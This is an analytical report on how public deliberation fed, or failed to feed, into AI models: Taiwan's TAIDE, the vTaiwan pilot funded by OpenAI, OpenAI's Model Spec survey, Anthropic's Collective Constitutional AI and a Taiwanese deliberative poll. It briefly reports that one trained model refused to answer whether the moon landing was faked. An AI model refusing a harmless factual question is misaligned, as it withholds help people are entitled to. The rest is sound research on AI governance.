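Many developers add preference training, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and the developer trains the model towards those choices. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025), for example, lists it in its subtitle as a third stage, after continued pretraining and instruction tuning. TAIDE's model card lists no such stage and no separate safety training. It warns that answers may be wrong and advises users to add their own security measures.

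### Teaching a fact and teaching a rule

Continued pretraining mainly teaches a model facts. Training on 30 years of Taiwanese news teaches it who was president in 1999, along with some of the news agency's outlook and ways of describing things. But pretraining is an imprecise way to teach a model a particular rule.

Instruction tuning and preference training are the natural places to teach a model citizens' norms. Suppose people in Tainan want a chatbot to admit when it cannot trace the source of a claim. If developers add a news report about this to the pretraining text, the model may learn that people in Tainan want this behavior. It can learn the behavior itself from a thousand conversations in which the assistant admits that it has no source.

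An operator can also set norms without training the model, by placing an instruction (a system prompt) before each conversation. The example prompt on TAIDE's model card describes the model as an AI assistant from Taiwan that is happy to help users from the standpoint of Taiwanese people. Anyone who downloads the model can replace this text with their own.

In *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, a commentary on Taiwan's AI policy, iamhlb (2026) explains that later tuning has limits. In one study set in Singapore, fine-tuning made a model 17.4 percentage points better on average at predicting the values of ethnic groups it had not seen in training, but for some groups the gap widened. Tang found a different limit when modifying DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that had memorised the line that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Tang got the model to handle Taiwan the way it handles disputed places such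 as Crimea and Kashmir, but steering it towards the opposite position did not reverse what it had memorised.

Constitutional AI, the method Tang says TAIDE used, was published by Anthropic in 2022 and is applied during the tuning stages. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, replacing human raters in preference training. A developer who did all this would have a list of principles, a set of rewritten answers and a set of comparisons as evidence.

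### Releases, scores and users

| Release | Built on | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE-LX-7B, April 2024 | Llama 2 | First public version, for office tasks |
| Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1, April 2024 | Llama 3 | Preview with a newer base |
| Llama3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat, February 2025 | Llama 3.1 | Takes in 131,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000 |
| Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat, August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 | Better at office tasks and longer conversations |
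| Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602, February 2026 | Gemma 3 | More training on Taiwanese culture, history and usage |

The team also released a 13-billion-parameter version for research only. After Meta announced Llama 3 on 19 April 2024, the team finished training and basic tests within four days. The model card lists 2,336 chip-hours, or about 32 hours if all 72 chips were running. According to iamhlb, the February 2026 model used 22 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. A comparable Singaporean project used about 100 billion tokens for one model and about 500 billion for another, though both totals covered more than one language.

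For the 2024 models, the team published scores on its own test of 500 questions:

| Model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Summaries | Articles | Letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.88 | 8.81 | 7.45 | 9.49 | 8.75 | 8.68 |
| TAIDE on Llama 3 (8B) | 7.77 | 8.28 | 8.50 | 9.61 | 8.95 | 8.62 |
| TAIDE on Llama 2 (7B) | 7.17 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 9.64 | 9.11 | 8.26 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 6.98 | 6.38 | 6.80 | 2.63 | 2.99 | 5.15 |

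TAIDE came close to GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, and far outscored a version of Llama 2 ten times its size. The widest gaps are in writing, perhaps partly because Llama 2 often replies in English to questions in Chinese. The team did not include plain Llama 3 in the comparison, so the second TAIDE's improvement could come more from Meta's better base model than from Taiwanese data.

These tasks test whether TAIDE writes a good letter, so their scores can't show whether it follows a norm that citizens chose. The project's other public test has the same limitation. Its 140 prompts cover tasks such as summarising, recommending and answering questions. According to *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the prompts and human experts checked them.

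People had downloaded TAIDE more than 170,000 times by February 2025, according to Radio Taiwan International's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025). Qualcomm's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1* describes a version that the chip company distributes for its own devices. A team in Tainan built a chatbot that helps schoolchildren learn English and Taiwanese Hokkien, which many families speak at home. Taiwan Business Bank uses TAIDE to help staff look up its financial products. National Chung Hsing University built a farming search engine called "Divine Farmer TAIDE". Its developer considers its answers more detailed than those of an earlier system based on ChatGPT, because the new one can draw on agriculture ministry reports.

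Wu Tsung-tsong, then head of the NSTC, compared TAIDE to a car engine that each field would use to "make their own cars". If so, developers who build on TAIDE can add their own norms, and a constitution in TAIDE itself would only partly govern the answers people get. Funding may limit further work on TAIDE, since the supercomputing centre said in 2025 that cuts to the NSTC's budget would make the project less effective.

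### What Tang has claimed

Tang's accounts differ on who did the work and whether it was finished. In one talk, Tang said the science ministry "is training" TAIDE with the public's "constitutional input". In the account that mentions hopes and fears, Tang said "we" had already tuned the model. In late 2023, Tang criticised the usual constitutional method as too static, and wanted citizens to keep correcting how a model understood them.

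Tang was well placed to know what the digital ministry did with the workshop transcripts. But TAIDE belonged to the NSTC, so the best evidence would come from the people who trained the model.

### What the builders' records show

The model card is the most useful of these records because it describes the training stages in detail, including the learning rates. It contains no constitution, rewritten answers or comparisons, and neither it nor Li's account mentions the workshops.

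TAIDE's timeline includes a booth at a technical conference on 18 August 2023 and a workshop for government ministries on 30 October. It leaves out the public workshops held between those dates, even though the NSTC's minister attended the one in Tainan. The closest thing to public input on the timeline is a February 2024 campaign that let teachers upload data. Teachers could add information to TAIDE this way, but uploading lesson material is different from deciding how a chatbot should behave. The timeline may not be fully reliable, since it dates a demonstration of a Llama 2 model to 14 June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2.

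The team did want to give the model values. In slides from April 2024, it listed "Taiwan value alignment" (台灣價值對齊) among its aims without explaining who chose the values or how. Speaking to the press, Lee, Wu and Chang attributed the model's Taiwanese character to data and culture. According to Lian, Lee stressed choosing local and varied text and excluding inappropriate terms. None of them credited the workshops, but this is weaker evidence than the card because journalists may not have asked about them.

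The released models don't show much sign of the workshops' influence either. Nearly everyone who voted on the idea in 2023 wanted AI content to label its sources, but the card does not list citing sources among TAIDE's features. "Divine Farmer TAIDE" does cite sources, but as part of a search engine the university built around the model. The team also released one line of models for the whole country, and has not explained how it reconciled the wishes of people in the two cities.

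### Where citizens' views could have entered

The 128,000 training conversations are missing from the record. Whoever decided what counted as a good answer about "Taiwanese values" could have worked from a list of principles drawn from the workshops. The team could also have had a model criticise and rewrite answers by those principles while producing the data, and the model card might still describe the whole process as fine-tuning. The team promised in April 2024 to publish these conversations, but by June 2026 the only public data sets on TAIDE's Hugging Face page were its two tests.

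The digital ministry may also have tuned its own copy of TAIDE on citizens' views. That would explain why Tang said "we" and why the builders' records don't mention it. But in that case, citizens' views would have shaped only an experiment inside the ministry, not the model that banks and schools downloaded.

Most likely, the ministry intended to give the workshop results to the TAIDE team, and may have tried it, and Tang later described this as a finished step in training the public model. By the grades set out at the start, the ministry collected citizens' views, but nobody has shown that the released TAIDE changed because of them.

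The promised conversations would be the best evidence if the team also published the instructions it used to generate them. A dated list of principles from the workshops would show that a constitution existed, but not that anyone trained a model on it. To prove the training, the NSTC would need to release a log showing which version of TAIDE was trained on the list, or one of the engineers would have to confirm it on the record.

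The team could test whether the principles made any difference by tuning the same base model twice, once with the citizens' principles and once without. Participants could then judge both versions' answers to the questions people discussed in Taipei and Tainan, without knowing which model wrote them. This would not take long, since the team trained and tested a whole release in four days.

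## What did OpenAI and Anthropic do with public input?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more than the TAIDE team has about how they used public input. Anthropic gave its Claude 3 models a principle that Americans had voted for, and OpenAI reworded a rule on political content after an international survey. vTaiwan had sent OpenAI the results of a deliberation held partly in Taiwan, but OpenAI's account of the survey mentions neither vTaiwan nor Taiwan.

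### A pilot on OpenAI's question

In May 2023, OpenAI announced grants for experiments that let the public help decide the rules for AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One grant went to Recursive Public, a pilot by vTaiwan, Chatham House (a think tank) and the AI Objectives Institute, which makes Talk to the City.

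"Recursive" meant that the results of one deliberation would feed into the next. The organisers argued that AI changes too quickly for the public to settle its rules once, as a legislature might with a law. They wanted an ongoing discussion from which anyone could take a "snapshot" of opinion.

vTaiwan and Chatham House set out the plan in their grant application. They took their question from a list that OpenAI had supplied. It asked what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local culture or law, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether AI should answer differently depending on where people use it. The applicants promised two snapshots that autumn and a declaration of values addressed to AI laboratories, among other things. About 80 per cent of the grant would pay for technology and facilitation staff. They also named a weakness: with no government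 committed to an outcome, people might have less reason to take part.

The final report, by Devine and colleagues, describes a different order, in which participants first set an agenda and contentious subjects then go to a second deliberation, the "deep dive". But the deep dive's question came from the application, so the organisers had chosen it before anyone set an agenda. The pilot therefore didn't really test the idea it was named after. Devine and colleagues partly concede this, saying they would have liked a longer period in which they "could truly test" how one process feeds another.

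### Who took part

The pilot had three cohorts: 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. (The report also gives the number who took part online as "700+", although the cohorts add up to 1,067. Some people may have signed up without voting.)

The organisers had no budget for recruitment. They found the international group through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and an Aspen Institute leadership programme. The young people came from a global network at Chatham House. In Taiwan, the organisers used existing contacts and social media, and directly approached some people with a stake in the subject.

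Members of the international group came from 52 countries, but 52 per cent lived in the UK. The same share said they worked in or around AI, and about 65 per cent were men. Devine and colleagues acknowledge this skew, which is roughly what one would expect from a British think tank's mailing lists.

However, they go too far in concluding that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in governing AI. They reached a thousand volunteers, many of whom were already in the field. To estimate how many other people want to take part, they would have needed to know how many saw the invitation and ignored it.

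### Why agreement fell on the narrower question

The international group voted on general priorities for governing AI. The other two groups took up the question about human rights and local culture.

| Group | Question | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | General priorities | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan | Rights and culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
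| Youth | Rights and culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Devine and colleagues read the figures as evidence that the public agrees on broad questions about AI but may not agree on narrower decisions. They are probably right, and one likely reason is that people can support one broad priority without giving up another. Participants agreed by 77 votes to 3 that people need education about the benefits and limits of generative AI, and the same voters could also support transparency laws and attention to AI's energy use. But someone who wants chatbots to give the same answer about women's rights everywhere can't also want the answer to vary by country. If a group is divided on that question, most statements on either side will fall short of 70 per cent.

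Counting agreement also misses statements that most participants reject. The young participants voted 207 to 55 (79 per cent, excluding passes) against the statement that ChatGPT should have different answers on women's rights in different countries. They voted 195 to 74 (72 per cent) against the statement that it should follow a country's laws even where these disrespect human rights. If the organisers counted only "agree" votes, as their wording suggests, neither statement would appear in the table as consensus, though both might have if they had been worded the other way round.

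The young people voted 144 to 106 in favour of a different statement, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions. The organisers' analyst described participants as split about evenly between universal principles and local adaptation. The votes suggest, more specifically, that a modest majority would let tradition shape an AI's answers, but most would not let it override women's rights. OpenAI could have used that finding as guidance, but a count of consensus statements does not show it.

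Taiwan's group agreed far more than the young people did on the same question, perhaps because its members mostly shared a legal system and a public debate, while the youth group was spread across the world. The groups also wrote and voted on different statements. To find out how much the question mattered, the organisers would have had to put the broad and narrow versions to the same people. (The report's summary gives 51 youth statements and its later pages give 59, but the share is tiny either way.)

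The organisers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the youth results, and found "strong alignment" between its summary and the human one. But they should have questioned Claude's totals. Its summary lists 17 statements in favour of adapting to local context, with 255 agreements and 104 disagreements in total, yet the statement about women's rights alone drew 207 disagreements. The totals must leave out some of the most unpopular statements, and a policymaker who relied on them would think that local adaptation had 71 per cent support.

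### Forty people in Taiwan

Taiwan's group was the only one that also met in person. Around 40 people attended, and another 36 added their opinions online afterwards. The meeting covered three subjects, and on each of them participants agreed about a principle and then disagreed about how to apply it:

- **Data and privacy.** Most wanted new rules to deal with AI's effects, but they argued about how far companies may go in using data.
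- **Bias.** Most thought AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased. They could not agree on who should have the final say.
- **Local answers.** Most wanted users to be able to switch between versions of an answer. They were divided on whether a model should adapt its answers to the place in the first place.

The proposal for a switch was the most useful result for a developer. It would let each user choose which norms the model follows, instead of settling which norms should govern everyone. It would not satisfy pluralists, or anyone who objects to a model giving some users an answer that denies other people's rights. But it is a specific request about how a model should work, and the published results of the ministry's workshops in Taipei and Tainan contain few of those.

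OpenAI was the audience for the pilot's results but had not committed to adopting them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked a "robust decision-making end point", a role they say Taiwan's parliament usually plays for vTaiwan. They recommended building the next pilot around "a single concrete decision made by industry", so that participants would have some limited power.

### What OpenAI took from the grants

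OpenAI published its lessons from the ten projects in January 2024. Several teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with limited access to digital technology. Both lessons apply to Recursive Public's recruitment. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is a reason to ask the public repeatedly and not to rely on any single result.

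OpenAI names Recursive Public twice in its lessons. In one, it groups the project with two others that looked for proposals with strong support across polarised groups. In the other, it cites the project's discussions as showing interest in using AI in democratic processes, along with caution about how much influence to give AI. Neither lesson addresses what a chatbot should do when human rights and local culture conflict, which was the question OpenAI had put on its list.

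OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior" and to run pilots using the grant teams' prototypes to steer its models.

In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk posted that April, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said the team was incorporating several prototypes into how OpenAI develops and releases models. He picked out five projects in his overview of the grants, including one that built a library of difficult cases for experts to judge. Recursive Public was not among the five, but he presented them only as examples, so the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI had dropped the pilot.

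Lee thought a company might want public input partly because no one could trust a small group always to choose well for the rest of humanity. He also expected models that people liked to sell better in local markets and to give legislators less cause for "more severe action". As an example of local adaptation, he said a bedtime story in Asia might put more emphasis on respect for elders. Few people would object to that, but the vTaiwan pilot had asked about women's rights, where adaptation can harm someone.

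### The survey on the Model Spec

Since May 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a document that defines how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some of the latest changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) described the company's next public input exercise in much more detail.

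OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible answers to each. Three answers represented different opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria for judging the answers. They did not have to read the Model Spec. They had to read English but could give their explanations in their own language.

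A reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The rankings differed mostly on what a model may say about politics, sex and graphic content, and on how far it may criticise pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI concluded that participants largely agreed with the Spec, but the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The company had earlier trained the ranker on human preference data, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The ranker's choices could therefore match people's because it had learned what people like, even where the Spec is vague. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec and see how far the figure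 falls.

The team used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, drafted a new rule and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the material and drafted the rule, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported it. At least once, the researcher caught something the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether either kind of proposal was what they had meant.

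### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not measure. It warned that it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules, which apply across its whole platform, than lower-level ones.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written for a broad audience on any subject, including a named politician or party, and keeps the ban on exploitation. In OpenAI's terms, this is a clarification, because the request fitted a principle already in the Spec and only the wording was unclear.

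OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have gone further. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, as LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

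These are fair reasons, because someone who ranks four answers to one request isn't prompted to think about a million personalised leaflets. But the same limitation applied to the proposals OpenAI accepted, and the company alone decided when it mattered. On political content, OpenAI adopted the public's preference only where it fitted existing policy.

OpenAI has kept its position on tailored campaigning. Its help page on political campaigns forbids "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution", even if a person checks them first. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment and other ways of gathering public feedback. This commits the company to keep asking for feedback, but not to any particular result.

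### Can any change be traced to vTaiwan?

On this evidence, no change to OpenAI's models or rules can be traced to vTaiwan. The August 2025 survey had its own participants, and OpenAI does not list Taiwan among their countries. They ranked answers on their own instead of voting on each other's statements, and they never met to discuss them. The only adopted change with published wording deals with political persuasion, which was not the pilot's question.

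There are two possible links, both thin. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote the lessons of January 2024, also worked on the 2025 survey, so some of what the team learned from the pilot may have carried over. OpenAI also suggested that future work could create several default settings, each reflecting a different set of values. This resembles the switch that most people at the Taiwan meeting wanted, but many others had argued for the same idea, and OpenAI doesn't credit the meeting for it.

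OpenAI could show whether the pilot influenced the Spec by publishing its internal record of where each change came from. Until then, vTaiwan can claim only that OpenAI paid for the pilot, received its results and commented on its method.

### How Americans wrote a constitution for Claude

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect by training a whole model on principles that members of the public had chosen. It did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, the digital ministry's partner. The exercise used Polis and belongs to the same movement as Taiwan's assemblies, but all the participants were adults in the United States, so the results don't show what people in Taiwan want from AI.

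For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not track race. The organisers excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because unscreened participants had given poor data in a trial. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is not very reassuring, because it suggests that the screening may have excluded a large minority of the country.

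The invitation, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (That makes 1,094, more than the number of participants the paper gives.)

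The team turned the votes into a constitution in five steps:

1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
2. The team ranked these by group-informed consensus, the Polis score that multiplies together the agreement in each group.
3. Two people counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and found 95. The team then took the highest-ranked public statements until it had 95 ideas too. The lowest score to get in was 0.723, which is what a statement would get with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups.
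4. Three people merged statements that made the same point.
5. The team reworded each result as an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The team tried to keep its own views out by having people work independently and changing as few words as possible, but its decisions still shaped the outcome. It based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's document, and a longer list would have included more divisive ideas. The moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do this. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with email access can report a crime, so the public's view on whether it should would now be useful.

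*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule. The Polis score limits this by requiring support in both groups, but it protects only minorities that Polis detects as a group. Disabled people, for example, were probably spread across both groups. They got a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, because most other participants supported it.

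### How the public's model compared

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers easy to understand. It also tended to describe good behaviour, such as being friendly, while Anthropic's more often described what the model should avoid. Anthropic had drawn partly on published sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The participants seem to have written almost all of their principles themselves, though one closely follows Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

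Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. It trained both by self-criticism and comparison, a method that Tang says was also used for TAIDE.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

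The people's ratings use the Elo scale from chess. The largest lead in the table is 22 points, which is small because it means winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons. It appears to favour Anthropic's constitution, but the paper is unclear because its table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The team tested for it with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. If a question mentions an old man and a young man and asks which of them could not work his phone, an unbiased model should reply that it can't tell. The public's model scored as less biased in all nine categories, including age, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

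Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. But the constitutions also differed in style, since the public's had no repeated ideas and was more positive. A list written by Anthropic's staff in the same style might have reduced bias just as much, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the public's values from the effect of how the team wrote them down. It does show that an American public can supply principles that work about as well as a company's.

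On a test of political opinions, the public's model matched Americans' survey answers slightly less well than the standard model, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot that stays out of politics, so training a model to share the public's opinions would have been a poor way to follow the public's wishes.

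The public's model answered more readily where there was evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

None of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution. The researchers found that the public's model tended to agree with its own principles when shown them, but a model can agree with a principle and still not follow it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows specific principles. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public asked for answers that are clear and concise and that reflect all sides of a situation, but on many subjects a model can't fully do both.

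### One principle in Claude 3

The model with the public constitution was an experiment. In March 2024, Anthropic (2024) announced the Claude 3 models, which it offered to customers. It said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and that the principle came from its research on Collective Constitutional AI.

This change is very small, but it is the best-documented effect of public input on a commercial model in any of these exercises, because Anthropic named the change and credited the exercise with it. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles even though it acknowledged how little the two constitutions had in common. They class the exercise as consultation because participants gave their views but had no power over the final model.

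Anthropic could fairly reply that it had promised an experiment, not a transfer of power. But the objection is harder to dismiss because the public's constitution performed about as well as the company's own and reduced measured bias, so poor performance was not an obvious reason to leave out the rest of it.

Even the disability principle may not have lasted in its original form. Anthropic has since replaced its 2023 list with *Claude's Constitution*, which explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways and relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic treats this document as the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour. To contribute to it, a public exercise would have to collect people's reasons as well as their votes, and Polis does not collect reasons.

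## What did the 447 people in the March 2024 assembly conclude?

For its second public deliberation on AI, Taiwan's digital ministry brought 447 people together online on 23 March 2024 to discuss what large platforms such as Facebook should do about false and AI-generated content. At least three quarters of them supported each proposal but one, including labels on AI content, heavy fines and a new test for language models. The exception was a rule making platforms disclose their algorithms, for which support fell from 83 per cent before the discussion to 56 per cent afterwards.

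### An afternoon with a software moderator

A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people would think about a subject if they had time, balanced information and other people to argue with, whereas an ordinary poll records the views of people who may never have considered it. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, more than 50 countries have used deliberative polling.

Tang explained the choice to a group of British policy consultants in May 2024, in a conversation published on SayIt, a transcript site. The Polis vote and workshops of 2023 were meant to find out what worried people. By 2024 anyone on the street could describe a scam or a misleading post, Tang argued, so the ministry could move on to choosing remedies. Meeting online was also cheaper, because Tang put the cost of Stanford's platform at a couple of thousand US dollars, which was negligible compared with train tickets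 for an in-person meeting.

The invitations came from 111, a number reserved for government text messages, so recipients could tell they were not a scam. About 170,000 of the 200,000 messages arrived, according to Tang, so the 1,760 valid replies amount to a response rate of about 1 per cent.

Seven academics and other experts met on 6 February to advise on the reading material and suggest speakers. The handbook introduced generative AI and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants also watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. They then joined groups of about ten on Stanford's platform, where software did the work of a moderator. It set the speaking order, timed each turn, encouraged quiet members to speak and displayed a live transcript. The groups discussed four questions in two sessions:

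- Should platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more closely?
- How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
- How should they use it to help users maintain information integrity?
- How should they use it to raise standards of information integrity?

Each group sent two questions to a panel of experts, and participants then took the survey again. The panel had ten members according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' first announcement and eight according to its full report. Tang has since said that each table had to find something all its members could live with. That rule does not appear in the full report, where the percentages come from individual answers.

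### What they supported

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The organisers counted 6 or more as support, 5 as neutral and 4 or less as opposition. The table shows support for the main proposals. The "before" figures come from subtracting the changes the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported.

| Proposal | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on platforms should draw on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% | −2.7 |
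| Users must label or watermark AI content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI content | about 86% | about 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
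| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should have offending AI systems suspended until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should teach users to check sources and spot AI content | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| Platforms should correct misinformation for users who saw it | 88.8% | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |
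| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support fell for 14 of the 15 proposals with a published change in percentage, but this does not mean that participants turned against them. Someone who moved from 6 to 5 stopped counting as a supporter without becoming an opponent, and a proposal that starts at 90 per cent has more room to fall than to rise. Many of the changes are also small. With a random sample of 436 people, the number who completed both surveys, a figure near 88 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so changes of 1 to 3 points are best treated as little or no change. The organisers tested whether average scores had changed significantly, but the ministry's text does not identify which changes were significant.

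The fall in support for suspending AI systems is probably too large to be due to chance, though five in six participants still wanted the government to be able to suspend them.

Many people changed their minds about the disclosure of algorithms. Before the discussion, this proposal was about as popular as civic oversight of fact-checking, but afterward the two were 24 points apart. The ministry does not explain why. Perhaps participants heard that publishing algorithms would help scammers avoid detection or give away trade secrets. It is also unclear how many people ended up opposed and how many became neutral. A legislator who had seen only the first survey would have greatly overestimated how firmly these people wanted the rule.

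The proposal most directly relevant to language models was for the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) to add criteria for information integrity and test whether models met them. After the discussion, 87.9 per cent supported it. The average score had hardly changed, from 8.14 to 8.19, so most of that support existed before the discussion.

The proposal was also easy to support because, as reported, it mentioned no drawbacks and left open who would decide what counts as accurate. The AIEC could therefore cite the result as public support for adding a test, but the result offers little guidance on what the test should contain. Other answers offer slightly more. Besides wanting AI to use diverse sources, 83.7 per cent thought its main source should be internationally accredited information. An evaluator would still have to decide what a model should do when the accredited sources all take one side.

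### Primary responsibility for everyone

The first discussion question presented self-regulation and government supervision as alternatives, but participants could agree with both in the survey. As the table shows, 85.3 per cent gave primary responsibility to the platforms and 86.2 per cent gave it to the government, so at least 71.5 per cent (85.3 + 86.2 − 100) agreed with both statements, although only one party can have primary responsibility.

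The ministry's summary of the survey gives only the figure for platforms and presents it as support for self-regulation. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), an entry on the case-study site Participedia, does the same. Participants were just as willing to put the government in charge, and 85.5 per cent wanted heavy fines, but a reader of either account could easily conclude that they wanted to leave the matter to the companies. A single question asking people to divide responsibility between the government and the platforms would have been much more useful to anyone drafting a law.

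The groups' questions to the experts, which the organisers sorted into ten concerns, reveal more about what made people hesitate. Participants asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether the fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. They asked how the government could fairly judge whether AI-generated content was true, and how it could evaluate AI without suppressing free speech. They also asked whether citizens would help make policy or whether experts would do it alone. These questions are harder than the survey questions, and most of them concern how a rule would work once everybody had agreed to have one.

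Soon after the event, the ministry announced three outcomes. The public should help make AI policy, standards and penalties. Platforms should pick out trustworthy information or provide ways to verify it. They should also manage information and security so that people can tell which platforms to trust.

The first outcome does not match any published survey question. The closest question was about a civic group overseeing fact-checking, which had less support than most proposals. The organisers probably inferred the outcome from the discussions. They also reported, again without a figure, that participants leaned towards giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID. Both claims may be correct, but the published results don't show how many people agreed with either proposal.

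### More hope, more worry and more trust

Participants finished the day more hopeful and more worried about AI. The share who saw a positive effect on their work rose by 11.5 points to 71.3 per cent, while the share who saw a negative effect rose by 11.9 points to 29.2 per cent. The share who saw a negative effect on daily life more than doubled, from 16.1 to 34.9 per cent. Participants' average score on a quiz also rose, from 3.5 correct answers to about 4.0.

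Trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2 per cent. Tang told the British consultants that the organisers had asked about trust because legislators had been questioning whether people trusted the ministry to hold companies such as Facebook to account.

The rise is weaker evidence on that point than it looks, because participants answered at the end of an event that the ministry had commissioned and that they rated 8 out of 10. Their trust in scholars and experts also rose by 9.8 points, and their trust in people in their community by 8.2. These similar rises suggest general goodwill after the event more than a judgement on the ministry.

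Tang also told the consultants that more than 85 per cent supported giving the state slightly more power. That fits the answers on fines and government responsibility. Trust in the ministry was much lower, and even after the event almost a third of participants did not say they trusted it.

Participants rated the group discussions, the core of the method, 7.0 out of 10, one of the lower ratings. They gave 8.0 to both the handbook and the session with experts. The software may have had little to do with the lower rating, because participants gave 8.1 to the statement that everyone in their group had taken part fairly equally. They gave only 7.0 for whether the groups had covered the important aspects of each topic.

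### How far they represented Taiwan

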